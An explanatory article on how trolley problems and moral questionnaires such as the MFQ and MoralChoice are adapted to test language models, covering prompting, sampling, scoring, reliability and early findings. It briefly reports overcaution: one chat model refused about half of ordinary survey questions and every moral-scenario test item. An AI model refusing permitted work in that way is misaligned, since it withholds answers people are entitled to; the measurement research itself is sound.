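# Trolley problems and moral questionnaires as tests of language models

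## What do trolley problems and moral questionnaires measure in people?

Philosophers and psychologists wrote trolley problems and moral questionnaires to study how people judge right and wrong. Around 2022, researchers began giving the same tests to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They scored the answers much as they would a person's, and often read the scores as the model's moral tendencies. How to interpret a model's score depends first on what the score means for a person, and psychologists still disagree about that.

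Nearly all of these tests are static instruments, in which the respondent answers each of a fixed set of items once, out of context, and gets a score. Some items are vignettes, which are short written cases for the respondent to judge. Others are general statements or considerations to rate on a scale. When an instrument covers several dimensions, such as care and loyalty, the respondent's scores together form their moral profile.

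### The switch and the footbridge

The trolley problem began as an illustration in an essay on abortion, *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967), which compares two cases. In one, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on the first track and one on the second, and anyone on the track the driver takes is sure to die. In the other, rioters are holding five hostages and demanding a culprit for a crime, and a judge can prevent the bloodshed only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases, one man's death would save five, yet people say without hesitation that the driver should steer toward the one man, while most are appalled at the idea of framing the innocent man.

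If only outcomes counted, the two cases would deserve the same verdict. Foot first considered the doctrine of the double effect, used by Catholic writers, under which a person may sometimes cause a harm he foresees but may not aim at that harm as an end or a means. The tram driver foresees a death but would achieve his aim even if the man on the track survived, whereas the judge needs his victim to die. Foot ultimately preferred to explain the difference by arguing that negative duties, to refrain from injuring others, are generally stricter than positive duties, to aid them. The driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can, but the judge would have to injure someone in order to aid others.

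The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson changed the tram to a trolley and gave the problem its name. In a 1976 paper, which *Murderer At The Switch* (Mahon, 2021) quotes at length, she replaced the driver with a passenger. A driver who does nothing kills five people, while a passenger who does nothing lets them die but kills nobody. *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) replaced the passenger with a bystander, who sees the trolley heading for five workmen and can throw a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. Most later research uses this version, called the switch case. On Foot's account, the bystander ought to do nothing, since his choice is between killing one and letting five die, but Thomson thought he was permitted to throw the switch.

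In Thomson's footbridge case, the numbers are the same, but the agent stands on a bridge over the track next to a very heavy man and can stop the trolley only by shoving him over the railing into its path. Everyone Thomson asked said that this would be wrong. Both cases are sacrificial dilemmas, meaning that the agent can save some people only by harming others. The puzzle is why this is permissible in the first case but not in the second.

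Thomson argued in 1985 that pushing the man off the bridge differs from turning the trolley because the push infringes his rights. Saving five lives is never enough by itself to justify killing, she held, because "rights trump utilities". But the bystander at the switch makes an existing threat fall on fewer people, and turning a trolley onto another track does not in itself infringe anyone's rights. Thomson also tested the explanation that the push is wrong because it uses the man as a tool. In her loop case, the side track bends back towards the five, so the trolley would reach them anyway if the one man's body did not stop it. She still thought that the agent may turn the trolley, even though the plan needs the man's body. Mahon reports that later in her career Thomson decided that throwing the switch is wrong too.

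So the cases have no agreed correct answers. Philosophers used them in contrasting sets to test principles against one another, and they were more interested in the difference between two verdicts than in either verdict alone.

### How the cases became measurements

Psychologists turned the cases into test items by fixing the wording and limiting the answers. In *Switching Away from Utilitarianism*, for instance, participants read about a man named John standing at a switch and choose between "yes, it is morally acceptable for John to throw it" and "no, it is not." This format, which allows only the listed options, is called a forced choice. The scoring is usually just as simple. *Individual and Environmental Correlates of Adolescents' Moral Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas* counted a "yes" as a utilitarian judgment and a "no" as a deontological one. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating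 Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) explains that on utilitarian theories the outcome determines whether an act is permissible, while on deontological theories some acts, such as treating a person merely as a means, are never permissible.

People's answers do not fully support those labels. In 1985, Thomson would have answered "yes" at the switch and been scored as a utilitarian there, although her argument was about rights. A "no" is ambiguous too. In both standard cases, following the rule against killing also means doing nothing, so a person who simply dislikes intervening gets the same score as a person of firm principle. Körner and Deutsch (2022), in *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life*, count this among the main faults of trolley-type items. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*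 (2025) addresses the problem by including vignettes in which a moral rule favours acting and cost–benefit reasoning favours doing nothing.

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest collection of human answers to the classic cases, gathered from 70,000 visitors to a website. The researchers asked what the man at the scene *should* do, whereas Thomson asked what he *may* do. Averaged over countries, 81% chose to sacrifice the one person in the switch case, 72% in the loop and 51% on the footbridge, and the order was the same in all 42 countries. In the footbridge case, unlike the switch, the man's death is the means of rescue and the agent has to push him. The loop has only the first of these features. Going by the averages, making the man's death the means of rescue lowers support by about 9 points, and the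 remaining 21-point drop is associated with the push.

Fränken and colleagues found a milder version of the pattern when they asked 100 people about everyday harms, such as an architect closing a park for renovation. People rated an act as less permissible when the harm was a means than when it was a side effect. Their ratings differed more between avoidable harms and harms that would have happened anyway. Whether the agent acted or failed to prevent the harm did not have the predicted effect.

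Awad and colleagues found the same order of acceptance across the trolley cases in every country they studied, but the level of acceptance varied. People accepted sacrifice more often in countries with high relational mobility, where it is easier to form new relationships; for the switch case, the correlation was 0.67. The researchers suggest that people who endorse sacrifice seem less trustworthy to others, so endorsing it is riskier where friends are hard to replace. The evidence is correlational, and the sample was self-selected (they estimate that a third were young, college-educated men). If they are right, answers to trolley problems partly reflect the social consequences of endorsing sacrifice.

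The trolley cases were a sideline on the Moral Machine website. In its main experiment, whose results were published in 2018, visitors chose which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes would spare. The groups differed in features such as number, age, sex, social status and whether they were people or pets. Because these features varied at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one raised the chance that a visitor would spare a character. Across some 40 million decisions, the strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer and the young over the old. The estimates describe how strong each preference is across a population, and researchers have since computed the same estimates for language models.

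### Moral foundations and the questionnaires

Trolley cases cover one sort of conflict, in which somebody comes to harm either way. Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists developed moral foundations theory to cover the rest of what people moralise about. According to *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024), the theory holds that concrete moral judgments reflect a small number of basic concerns, which people and cultures weight differently. The usual list has five of these foundations: care (dislike of others' pain), fairness (justice, rights and reciprocity), loyalty (attachment to one's group), authority (respect for rank and tradition) and purity (which grows out of disgust and the fear of contamination). Researchers call care and fairness the individualizing foundations and the other three the binding foundations. Under a rival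 theory, dyadic morality, harm is the only foundation.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, or MFQ, is the standard way to measure these concerns. It has 30 scored items in two halves, each with three items per foundation. In the relevance half, respondents rate how relevant a consideration, such as whether someone acted unfairly, is to their judgments of right and wrong, from 0 ("not at all relevant") to 5 ("extremely relevant"). In the agreement half, they rate statements from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Two unscored items catch inattentive respondents. One, in the relevance half, is whether someone was good at maths, which an attentive person should rate low. The other is the statement that it is better to do good than to do bad.

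The score for a foundation is the mean of its six ratings. A respondent who rates the care items 5, 4, 5, 3, 4 and 5 has a care score of 26/6, or 4.33. That score is hard to interpret without a comparison. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) reports scores from a Norwegian web panel of 1,282 adults and compares language models against them. The Norwegian version uses a scale from 1 to 6 and adds the ratings instead of averaging them, so sums run from 6 to 36. The third column of the table converts the panel's averages to the original scale.

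| Foundation | Mean sum (6–36) | Same mean on the 0–5 scale | Standard deviation of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 26.7 | 3.45 | 4.2 |
| Fairness | 27.0 | 3.50 | 3.8 |
| Loyalty | 21.6 | 2.60 | 4.6 |
| Authority | 22.0 | 2.67 | 4.5 |
| Purity | 20.0 | 2.33 | 5.0 |

The invented respondent would have a care sum of 32 in Norway, a little over one standard deviation above the average. The original researchers had already dropped 35 inattentive respondents from the same data. Of the rest, 92.2% passed a somewhat stricter check by Andersen and Dichas, which required an answer on the correct side of the scale for both attention items. Only 33% gave the most extreme correct answer to both.

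In 2023 Mohammad Atari and colleagues published a revision of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the MFQ-2, after work with non-Western populations. They split fairness into equality (equal treatment and equal outcomes) and proportionality (reward according to merit). With care, loyalty, authority and purity, that makes six foundations, measured by 36 items. The MFQ-2 also drops the original's two-part format. According to *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025), respondents rate every statement from 1 to 5 by how well it describes them. One loyalty item is that children should learn loyalty to their country.

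People state their general values in both versions of the MFQ, but in the Moral Foundations Vignettes, by Scott Clifford and colleagues (2015), they judge specific acts. Each vignette describes in one sentence a violation meant to involve a single foundation, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers or an athlete taking a shortcut in a marathon. Respondents rate how wrong the act is, from "not at all" to "extremely", and their score for a foundation is the average over its vignettes. Researchers have validated 68 of the vignettes in both the United States and Brazil, and the set includes a sixth foundation, liberty, which concerns resentment of domination.

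Another test that recurs in research on language models is the Defining Issues Test, which James Rest built in the 1970s on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. Respondents read dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife, then rate and rank a list of considerations by their importance for the decision. The main score is the weight they give to general principles rather than self-interest or convention, so the test concerns a person's reasons more than their verdict.

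The Political Compass Test is an online quiz of 62 propositions, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. It places the respondent on two axes, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. It did not originate in academic psychology, and its makers do not publish the scoring formula.

The World Values Survey is an international survey that researchers repeat in waves; the seventh wave has 290 items. Haslett and colleagues used the 19 items on ethics, in which people rate actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10 ("always justifiable"). Researchers compare a respondent's pattern of answers with those of national samples, and there is no overall moral score.

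### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent scores are when researchers measure the same thing again or in an equivalent form. The simplest check is test-retest, in which the same people take the same test twice and researchers correlate the two sets of scores. In the 2011 paper on the MFQ, Graham and colleagues reported correlations from .68 for fairness to .82 for purity after about a month. A second check uses alternate forms, which are two sets of different items that should yield the same score.

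The third and commonest needs only one sitting. Cronbach's alpha gauges how far the items of a scale vary together:

α = (k / (k − 1)) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items. If the items were uncorrelated, the variance of the total would equal the sum of the item variances, and alpha would be zero. The more the items rise and fall together across people, the closer alpha comes to 1. Andersen and Dichas report alphas of .62 for care, .64 for fairness, .71 for loyalty, .68 for authority and .72 for purity in the Norwegian sample.

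These values are modest. With six items, an alpha of .62 corresponds to an average correlation of about .2 between any two items, and .72 to about .3. The standard error of measurement for an individual's score is the standard deviation times the square root of (1 − α), which for care is 4.2 × √0.38, or about 2.6 points. A 95% range around the invented respondent's sum of 32 therefore runs from about 27, barely above the Norwegian average, to the maximum of 36. The average of all 1,282 people has a standard error of about 0.1. The MFQ is therefore better suited to comparing groups, such as liberals and conservatives, than to describing a single respondent.

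A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended trait. Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same trait, and the MFQ has a reasonable record on this in people. Nunes and colleagues cite studies in which people condemned violations, in the vignettes, of the same values they rated as important on the MFQ, and work in which MFQ scores predicted answers to sacrificial dilemmas. MFQ scores also differ between liberals, conservatives and libertarians. But all of this evidence links answers on one form to answers on another. Ecological validity, which is agreement between test scores and behaviour in realistic tasks, is much harder to show.

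### Does the MFQ measure five things?

A questionnaire with five subscales does not necessarily measure five traits. Psychologists use factor analysis to find out how many dimensions a set of items has. The method looks for a small number of underlying variables that would account for the correlations among the items. Graham and colleagues reported in 2011 that a five-factor model fitted their data better than simpler models did. In 2020, however, Kathryn Iurino and Gerard Saucier reported that they could not confirm the five-factor model across 27 countries using a short form of the MFQ.

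The Norwegian figures show the same difficulty. Care and fairness correlate at .61, and the three binding foundations correlate with one another at .64 to .67. Measurement error lowers these correlations, and dividing each by the square root of the product of the two scales' alphas corrects for it. After correction, loyalty and authority correlate at about .96, care and fairness at about .97, and purity with the other binding foundations at roughly .9. These values are probably somewhat high, because alpha tends to understate reliability. Even so, the questionnaire clearly separates two clusters in this sample but barely separates the foundations within them, so a difference of a point or two between a respondent's loyalty and authority scores deserves little weight.

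The theory's supporters can reply that they never regarded the list as closed, and that they rebuilt the questionnaire as the MFQ-2 when the cross-cultural evidence came in. Haslett and colleagues credit the MFQ-2 with picking up cultural differences in emphasis. But in their reanalysis of answers from 517 Chinese and 515 American respondents, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese. The researchers take this as a sign of how much values vary within one society. It is also a reason not to treat a national average as a description of individuals.

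### Do sacrificial dilemmas predict conduct?

In 2014, Christopher Bauman and colleagues made the best-known case against the dilemmas, arguing that people find trolley problems funny but real moral choices sobering, that the situations are unlike any people face, and that they may not engage the same mental processes as real moral choices. Körner and Deutsch later found some experimental support for this. They wrote dilemmas based on historical events, which participants spent more time on and took more seriously than trolley-type dilemmas.

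Findings may also fail to transfer between cases with the same structure. People judge the standard trolley case differently depending on the role of the person who has to choose. When Gold, Pulford and Colman moved the problem to a more familiar setting in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (2014), this effect reversed.

In the most direct test of conduct, *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018), students first answered a series of hypothetical dilemmas online, along with questionnaires on traits such as empathy and antisocial tendencies. A week or two later, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*, 192 of them came to a laboratory and saw an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. They were told that the five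 mice would get a painful shock unless they pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. They did not know that the shocks were fake. Another group only imagined the same choice.

Answers to the hypothetical dilemmas predicted some of what people felt and thought about the decision, but not whether they pressed the button. People who only imagined the mice were twice as likely to let the five mice be shocked as people who had the cages in front of them, so the hypothetical version overstated participants' attachment to the rule against doing harm.

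In a reply in the same journal, Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) pointed out that this was not the first comparison of real and hypothetical trolley problems, and that Bostyn and colleagues had changed the victims to mice and the harm to a shock. These changes are a fair reason for caution about the missing correlation, since a person's view on killing a stranger may have little to do with how they treat a mouse. They do not explain the gap between the real and imagined groups, because both groups were given the same dilemma about mice. Bostyn and Roets (2019) stood by their conclusion that people react differently to real dilemmas, and gave that gap as one of their three reasons.

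Dillon Plunkett and Joshua Greene defended the dilemmas as a way to isolate the processes behind moral judgment by changing one feature of a case at a time. In their view, researchers who expect a trolley problem to forecast behaviour have mistaken its purpose. This is a persuasive defence of the psychology, and the steady ordering of switch, loop and footbridge across 42 countries is the sort of result that such comparisons are meant to produce. But the defence supports only comparisons between cases, not the practice of giving somebody a handful of dilemmas, counting the "yes" answers and calling the total a moral disposition.

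## How is a test written for people given to a language model?

A person fills in a questionnaire once, and those answers are the data. A language model can give different answers to the same item, some more probable than others. Researchers have to decide what text to send the model, how many answers to collect and how to turn them into a score. Each decision can change the result even if the items stay the same.

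### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts these numbers into probabilities that each token comes next. The software draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the draw as a weighted random choice controlled by a setting called the temperature. If z_i is the number for token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

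p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the token "A" has a probability of 0.6 and "B" has 0.4. At a temperature of 0.5 the probabilities become 0.69 and 0.31, and as the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "A" approaches 1. At zero the software takes the most probable token. The same model would therefore choose A in about six runs out of ten at a temperature of 1, and in every run at zero.

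A model trained only to predict text might continue a questionnaire item with another item. Instruction tuning, which trains the model further to follow instructions and often to give responses that people prefer, makes it much more likely to answer the question. But the tuned model may also open with a word such as "Sure" or refuse a sensitive question, as Wang, Ma and colleagues point out in *My Answer is C* (2024), and both behaviors complicate scoring.

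### Writing the prompt

Researchers commonly keep the original items and reformat them as prompts, according to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a systematic review. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) uses a minimal prompt. The model is told that it is completing a psychometric questionnaire and must respond with a single integer, then is given the questionnaire's own instructions, the response scale and one item.

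Other researchers add much more to the prompt. The one in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) includes a rule for applying items written for people to an AI, an identity and stance to answer from, and an instruction about stable tendencies. Such additions are reasonable, since an item about love of one's country makes little sense when put to a model without explanation. But asking a model to answer from stable tendencies may itself make its answers more consistent.

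The requested format affects which answers can be scored. *R.U.Psycho?* (Schelb, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) presents software for giving questionnaires to models and compares three wordings of the instructions on a questionnaire about motivation. With instructions like those for a human respondent, rule-based checks discarded about 2% of responses. When the researchers also explained the multiple-choice format and asked for JSON, a structured data format, the checks discarded 1.2% and no model refused.

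Researchers must also choose between giving the items in separate conversations and giving them all in one. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, cleared the conversation after every question so that no answer could influence the next. As they acknowledge, people do not usually use chatbots this way. In *AI Psychometrics* (2026), the researchers put the questions in random order, assigned the first answer at random, and then took the model's most probable answer to each later question given all the earlier questions and answers. This is closer to how a person fills in a paper form, but a high first answer may raise the later ones. The answers would then rise and fall together across runs for a reason unrelated to any trait, which would inflate Cronbach's alpha.

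Most prompts also force a choice by limiting the model to a letter, a number or "yes" and "no". Wang and colleagues found that showing the model an example of the format can determine its answer. They gave Llama2-70b-Chat, a 2023 model from Meta, an invented example that ended in "Answer: C". The model's most probable first token was then "C" on about 85% of the survey questions, compared with 32% when they only told it to start with a letter. They shuffled the options between runs, so "C" did not stand for any particular opinion.

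### Reading the answer

Researchers read a forced choice in two main ways. They can pick whichever of the tokens "A", "B" and "C" has the highest probability at the start of the response, or they can let the model write its response and work out which option the text expresses. The token method takes little computation and needs no interpretation of text, but it requires access to the probabilities. In 2023, according to Scherrer and colleagues, neither OpenAI's GPT-4 nor Anthropic's claude-v1.3 gave direct access to them.

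A model's most probable first token and its written answer often indicate different options. Wang and colleagues asked six open models 414 survey questions on public issues, with the options in ten orders. The two methods disagreed 66% of the time for Llama2-7b-Chat and 13% of the time for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals caused much of the disagreement, but not all of it. When the researchers shuffled the options, the written answers were also more consistent than the first-token answers in five of the six models. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports the same advantage for written answers. These models are old, but the problem comes from the first-token method itself, because the first token contains no answer when a response opens with a pleasantry or a passage of reasoning.

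Researchers have to match a model's written answers to the test's options, and this step introduces errors. Wang and colleagues found that simple string matching classified only 55% of their test responses correctly, while a model trained on labelled examples reached 99%. Schelb and colleagues found the reverse on 484 responses that they labelled by hand. Counting the words shared with each option worked better than a trained model, even though this method can select an option that the model rejected. The better method evidently depends on how the models phrase their answers, so each study needs to check some of its own responses by hand.

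Refusals are harder to deal with, because a refusal matches none of the options but is still part of how the model responds to moral questions. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Llama2-7b-Chat refused to answer 51% of the survey questions. It also refused every item in the moral scenarios section of MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge. The token method still produced an answer to each of those items, because it ranks the option letters regardless of the text that follows, even though the model's written responses contained no answers.

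Scherrer and colleagues handled refusals in three ways. They began each prompt with rules, including one against starting the answer with "As an AI language model" or "I cannot". They excluded invalid answers. If a model gave no valid answer to a scenario in a given wording, they set the probability of each action to 0.5. This last rule can produce odd scores, because a model that refuses nine times out of ten and answers once counts as completely certain, but one that refuses all ten times counts as completely undecided. They published the refusal rates, so readers can see which models the rule affects most.

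### Repeating and combining answers

Researchers sample several answers to each question because a single answer is weak evidence of how likely the model is to choose each option. If a model is evenly split between two options, the standard error of the estimated probability is 0.16 after ten independent answers and 0.06 after sixty.

The next decision is how to combine the answers. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.6 on each of ten dilemmas. Its mean score is 0.6, but with enough repetitions a majority vote gives "yes" on all ten, the same result as for a model that always answers "yes". On a rating scale from 0 to 5, a model that answers 0 half the time and 5 the other half has a mean of 2.5, although it never gives an answer near the middle. Averaging over items also hides differences. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, point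 out that a mean near 0.5 may come from many undecided answers or from a mixture of confident answers in opposite directions.

Some researchers set the temperature to zero and record one answer per item. On tests with correct answers, this seems to do little harm. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) cites an earlier finding that changing the temperature between 0 and 1 did not significantly affect multiple-choice performance, and its own results on MMLU agree. Moral dilemmas are different because a model may be almost evenly split between answers, and at a temperature of zero it gives the slightly more likely one every time. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a true/false example by Miller in which the expected score is 2/3 at a temperature of 1 and 3/4 at zero.

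Repeating a prompt at temperature zero also doesn't test how stable a model's answers are. The software always takes the most probable token, so the setting itself makes the answers identical. A model with a 51% probability of answering A and one with a 99% probability would both answer A in all of a hundred runs, so those runs amount to one observation.

In practice, responses from commercial services vary a little even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to the load on the server. The server processes requests in batches, the size of a batch affects the order in which it adds numbers, and rounding makes the sums differ slightly. According to *GYROval*, the laboratory got 80 different responses from 1,000 runs of one prompt, and 1,000 identical ones after it made the calculation independent of batch size. Because server traffic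 causes this variation, neither the variation nor its absence is evidence about the model's morals. Some models, such as GPT-5, do not let users choose a temperature, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025).

Retesting a person after a month is informative because the person has had time to forget their answers and may be in a different mood. Nothing comparable happens to a model between two runs of the same prompt, so researchers testing its stability have to change something themselves, such as the wording, the surrounding conversation or the model version.

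### MoralChoice

Scherrer and colleagues designed MoralChoice, an early survey, to address these problems. It has 1,367 scenarios, each with a short context and two possible actions. In 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, one action is clearly better, such as waiting for a pedestrian rather than hitting them. The other 680 are high-ambiguity scenarios with no clearly better action, such as one in which a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die.

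The scenarios cover ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality, including "do not kill", "do not deceive" and "do your duty". GPT-4 drafted the low-ambiguity scenarios. The researchers removed duplicates, then dropped any scenario in which at least two of three human annotators saw no clearly better action. For the other set, they wrote 100 scenarios by hand, gave them as examples to an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, and reviewed the 2,000 drafts it produced themselves.

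The researchers preferred scenarios to questionnaires because questions about one's own traits assume a respondent with agency, and there is disagreement about whether language models have any. They also wanted situations like those in which users ask a chatbot for advice. The match is loose because most of the prompts ask what the model would do if it were the driver or the doctor.

The researchers gave the model each scenario in six forms, combining three question templates with two orders of the actions. In one template the model answers "A" or "B", in another it repeats its chosen action word for word, and in the third it answers "yes" or "no" to whether it prefers one action to the other. They sampled five responses per form for the low-ambiguity scenarios and ten for the others, all at a temperature of 1.

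Their basic measure is the action likelihood, the probability that a model's response expresses a choice of action a in scenario x:

p(a | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over every response s that expresses a choice of a

Nobody can list every possible response, so the researchers estimated this as the share of valid sampled responses that chose the action. They did so separately for each question form z and then averaged over the set Z of six forms, which gives the marginal action likelihood:

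p̄(a) = (1 / |Z|) × Σ_z p(a | z(x))

Entropy measures how undecided the model is. With two actions and logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 bits, when the model always chooses the same action, to 1 bit, when it is evenly split:

H(p) = −Σ_a p(a) × log₂ p(a)

High entropy in the averaged answers can come from indecision or from sensitivity to the form of the question. To separate the two, Scherrer and colleagues computed the entropy within each form and averaged the results, which they call QF-E. They then measured how far the answers to each form, p_z, lie from the average over forms, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and subtracted the mean from 1 to get the question-form consistency, or QF-C:

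KL(p_z ‖ p̄) = Σ_a p_z(a) × log₂(p_z(a) / p̄(a))

QF-C = 1 − (1 / |Z|) × Σ_z KL(p_z ‖ p̄)

When every form has equal weight, the entropy of the average is exactly the mean entropy within forms plus the mean divergence between them.

This example uses only the two orders of the A/B template and a hypothetical model that picks whichever action is labeled A with probability 0.9. The model chooses action 1 with probability 0.9 when that action comes first and 0.1 when it comes second. The table compares this model with two others.

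| Invented model | Action 1 chosen when listed first | Action 1 chosen when listed second | Average | Entropy of the average (bits) | Mean entropy within each order | Divergence between orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows position | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Evenly split | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prefers action 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The divergence of 0.53 bits shows that position drives the first model's answer. A researcher who used only one order would miss this and conclude that the model has a firm moral view, and repeating that prompt at temperature zero would seem to confirm it. Looking only at the average would also hide the effect, because the model would appear perfectly ambivalent, like the second. Scherrer and colleagues treated a QF-E below 0.7 as certain and a QF-C below 0.6 as inconsistent. The first model has 0.47 on both,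 so it would count as certain but inconsistent.

Small samples make the estimates rougher than the formulas suggest. A model that chooses an action with probability 0.9 gives the same answer five times in a row in about 59% of cases, and its estimated entropy is then zero instead of 0.47. Models' answers therefore look less variable than they are, and averaging over hundreds of scenarios does not remove this bias. Small samples also create chance differences between question forms, which the consistency measure counts as real. The three templates are all in English and cover only a few of the ways a user might ask the question.

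### What MoralChoice found in 2023

Scherrer and colleagues surveyed 28 models from seven companies in May and June 2023. In the low-ambiguity scenarios, most models gave a high probability to the commonsense action, but some of the smallest did not. Three small OpenAI models were fairly certain of their answers within each form of a question but inconsistent across forms, while small models from Google and BigScience were uncertain in every form. In a few scenarios, often about sport or games, at least a quarter of the models strongly preferred the worse action, such as faking a foul in basketball.

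Only GPT-4 and Anthropic's claude-instant-v1.1 consistently chose the better action. GPT-4's result deserves some caution because GPT-4 had written these scenarios under an instruction to make action 1 the obvious choice. The human annotators confirmed that the choices were clear, but their check did not remove GPT-4's familiarity with the material.

In the high-ambiguity scenarios, most models were uncertain, as the researchers had expected, but seven were not, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and claude-v1.3. The seven models' marginal entropy averaged 0.7 bits, equivalent to a split of about 80 to 20. Four of them also agreed closely with one another: GPT-4, claude-v1.3, claude-instant-v1.1 and Google's text-bison-001. Their action likelihoods all correlated with one another at 0.75 or higher, while none of the four correlated above 0.28 with any model in a second cluster, made up mostly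 of open models. In the case of the dying mother, all four preferred to refuse. Scherrer and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences produced these shared leanings, but did not test this.

The widespread uncertainty of 2023 did not last. In November 2025, Sauter and Schirmer gave 302 of the high-ambiguity scenarios, some slightly reworded, to 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They kept the six forms, sampled each ten times and switched off the models' reasoning features, which made only marginal differences in their tests. For 19 of the 22 models, the median probability of choosing the rule-breaking action was below 0.5, and newer releases from most companies were more decisive than older ones. The choice of scenarios may explain part of the contrast with 2023, since Sauter and Schirmer kept only those in which exactly one action broke the rule in question.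 But Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, was much less decisive than the recent models on the same scenarios, so selection is unlikely to explain all of it.

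## What did moral and political questionnaires report about models?

Researchers gave moral questionnaires to language models to find out whether training on human text had left the models with recognisable moral priorities and, if so, whose. Most reported that it had. Within a few years, they matched these priorities first to young American liberals, then to conservatives, then to liberals again. Part of this change came from how they used the questionnaires.

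### Delphi

Delphi, one of the first models to be given a moral questionnaire, was built to make moral judgments. The Allen Institute for AI released it in October 2021, after training it on 1.7 million examples of people's judgments about everyday situations. When a user described an act, Delphi labelled it good, bad or discretionary and gave a short comment such as "It's ok". Its developers had not taught it any general principles. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) used questionnaires to test whether Delphi had learned any from the examples.

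The models answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) and two others. The Community, Autonomy and Divinity Scale has 44 items on how much right and wrong depend on personal rights, the community and religion. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale has nine statements on two separate parts of utilitarian thinking. One is impartial beneficence, the view that everyone's welfare counts equally, and the other is instrumental harm, the view that harming some people can be justified for the greater good.

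Delphi could not rate items from 0 to 5, so the researchers turned each item into several short statements and counted Delphi's labels. In the agreement half of the MFQ, Delphi agreed with every statement and rejected nearly every direct negation, which would have given all five foundations close to full marks. The researchers therefore added milder opposites, such as "Sometimes I am not proud of my country's history", and gave points for rejecting those too. Because Delphi got high scores by rejecting even qualified dissent, while people get them by agreeing strongly, its scores can be compared with one another but not with human averages.

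Delphi scored highest on care and fairness, lower on authority and purity, and lowest on loyalty. On the other scales, it favoured autonomy and agreed with every statement supporting impartial beneficence and with none supporting instrumental harm. Fraser and colleagues thought these answers reflected the morality of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, who had probably supplied most of the training judgments.

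They then used the scores to predict Delphi's verdicts on vignettes. Because Delphi had rejected instrumental harm, they expected it to judge that sacrificing one person for several is wrong. It did so in the footbridge case and eight other sacrificial dilemmas, but it judged pulling the switch in the trolley case to be acceptable. Because it had scored high on autonomy, they expected it to accept five acts that are disgusting but hurt nobody, such as a family eating its dead dog, but it labelled all five as wrong. It also labelled 11 of 16 merely odd acts as wrong, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad, although people had rated these acts 0.2 on average on a wrongness scale from 0 to 4.

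All nine successful predictions were of the verdict "wrong", which Delphi gave to 25 of the 31 vignettes, so they are less impressive than they look. Delphi's answers also changed for no moral reason. An early version commented "It's murder" on aborting a baby, while version 1.0.4 called it acceptable. Fraser and colleagues still described Delphi's ethical framework as "surprisingly consistent", with exceptions.

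Gabriel Simmons's *Moral Mimicry* (2022) tested whether general-purpose language models change their moral language when the prompt states a political identity. According to Aksoy's *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024), Simmons found that models could reproduce the moral foundations associated with American liberals and conservatives. A questionnaire given without a stated identity therefore captures only one of the profiles such a model can produce.

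### GPT-3 and PaLM on the MFQ

In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023), Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues gave the MFQ to Google's PaLM and four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 (Babbage, Curie, DaVinci2 and DaVinci3). Each prompt contained one item, the possible ratings and an invented example, such as "The sky is blue" with the label "very relevant". They varied the example's label to avoid biasing the results, and took the most frequent answer as the model's answer.

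The paper's main text gives 50 runs per item, but its appendix gives six, one for each possible label. The difference probably matters little, because the temperature was set to zero, and at that setting 50 runs with only six different labels provide hardly more information than six runs.

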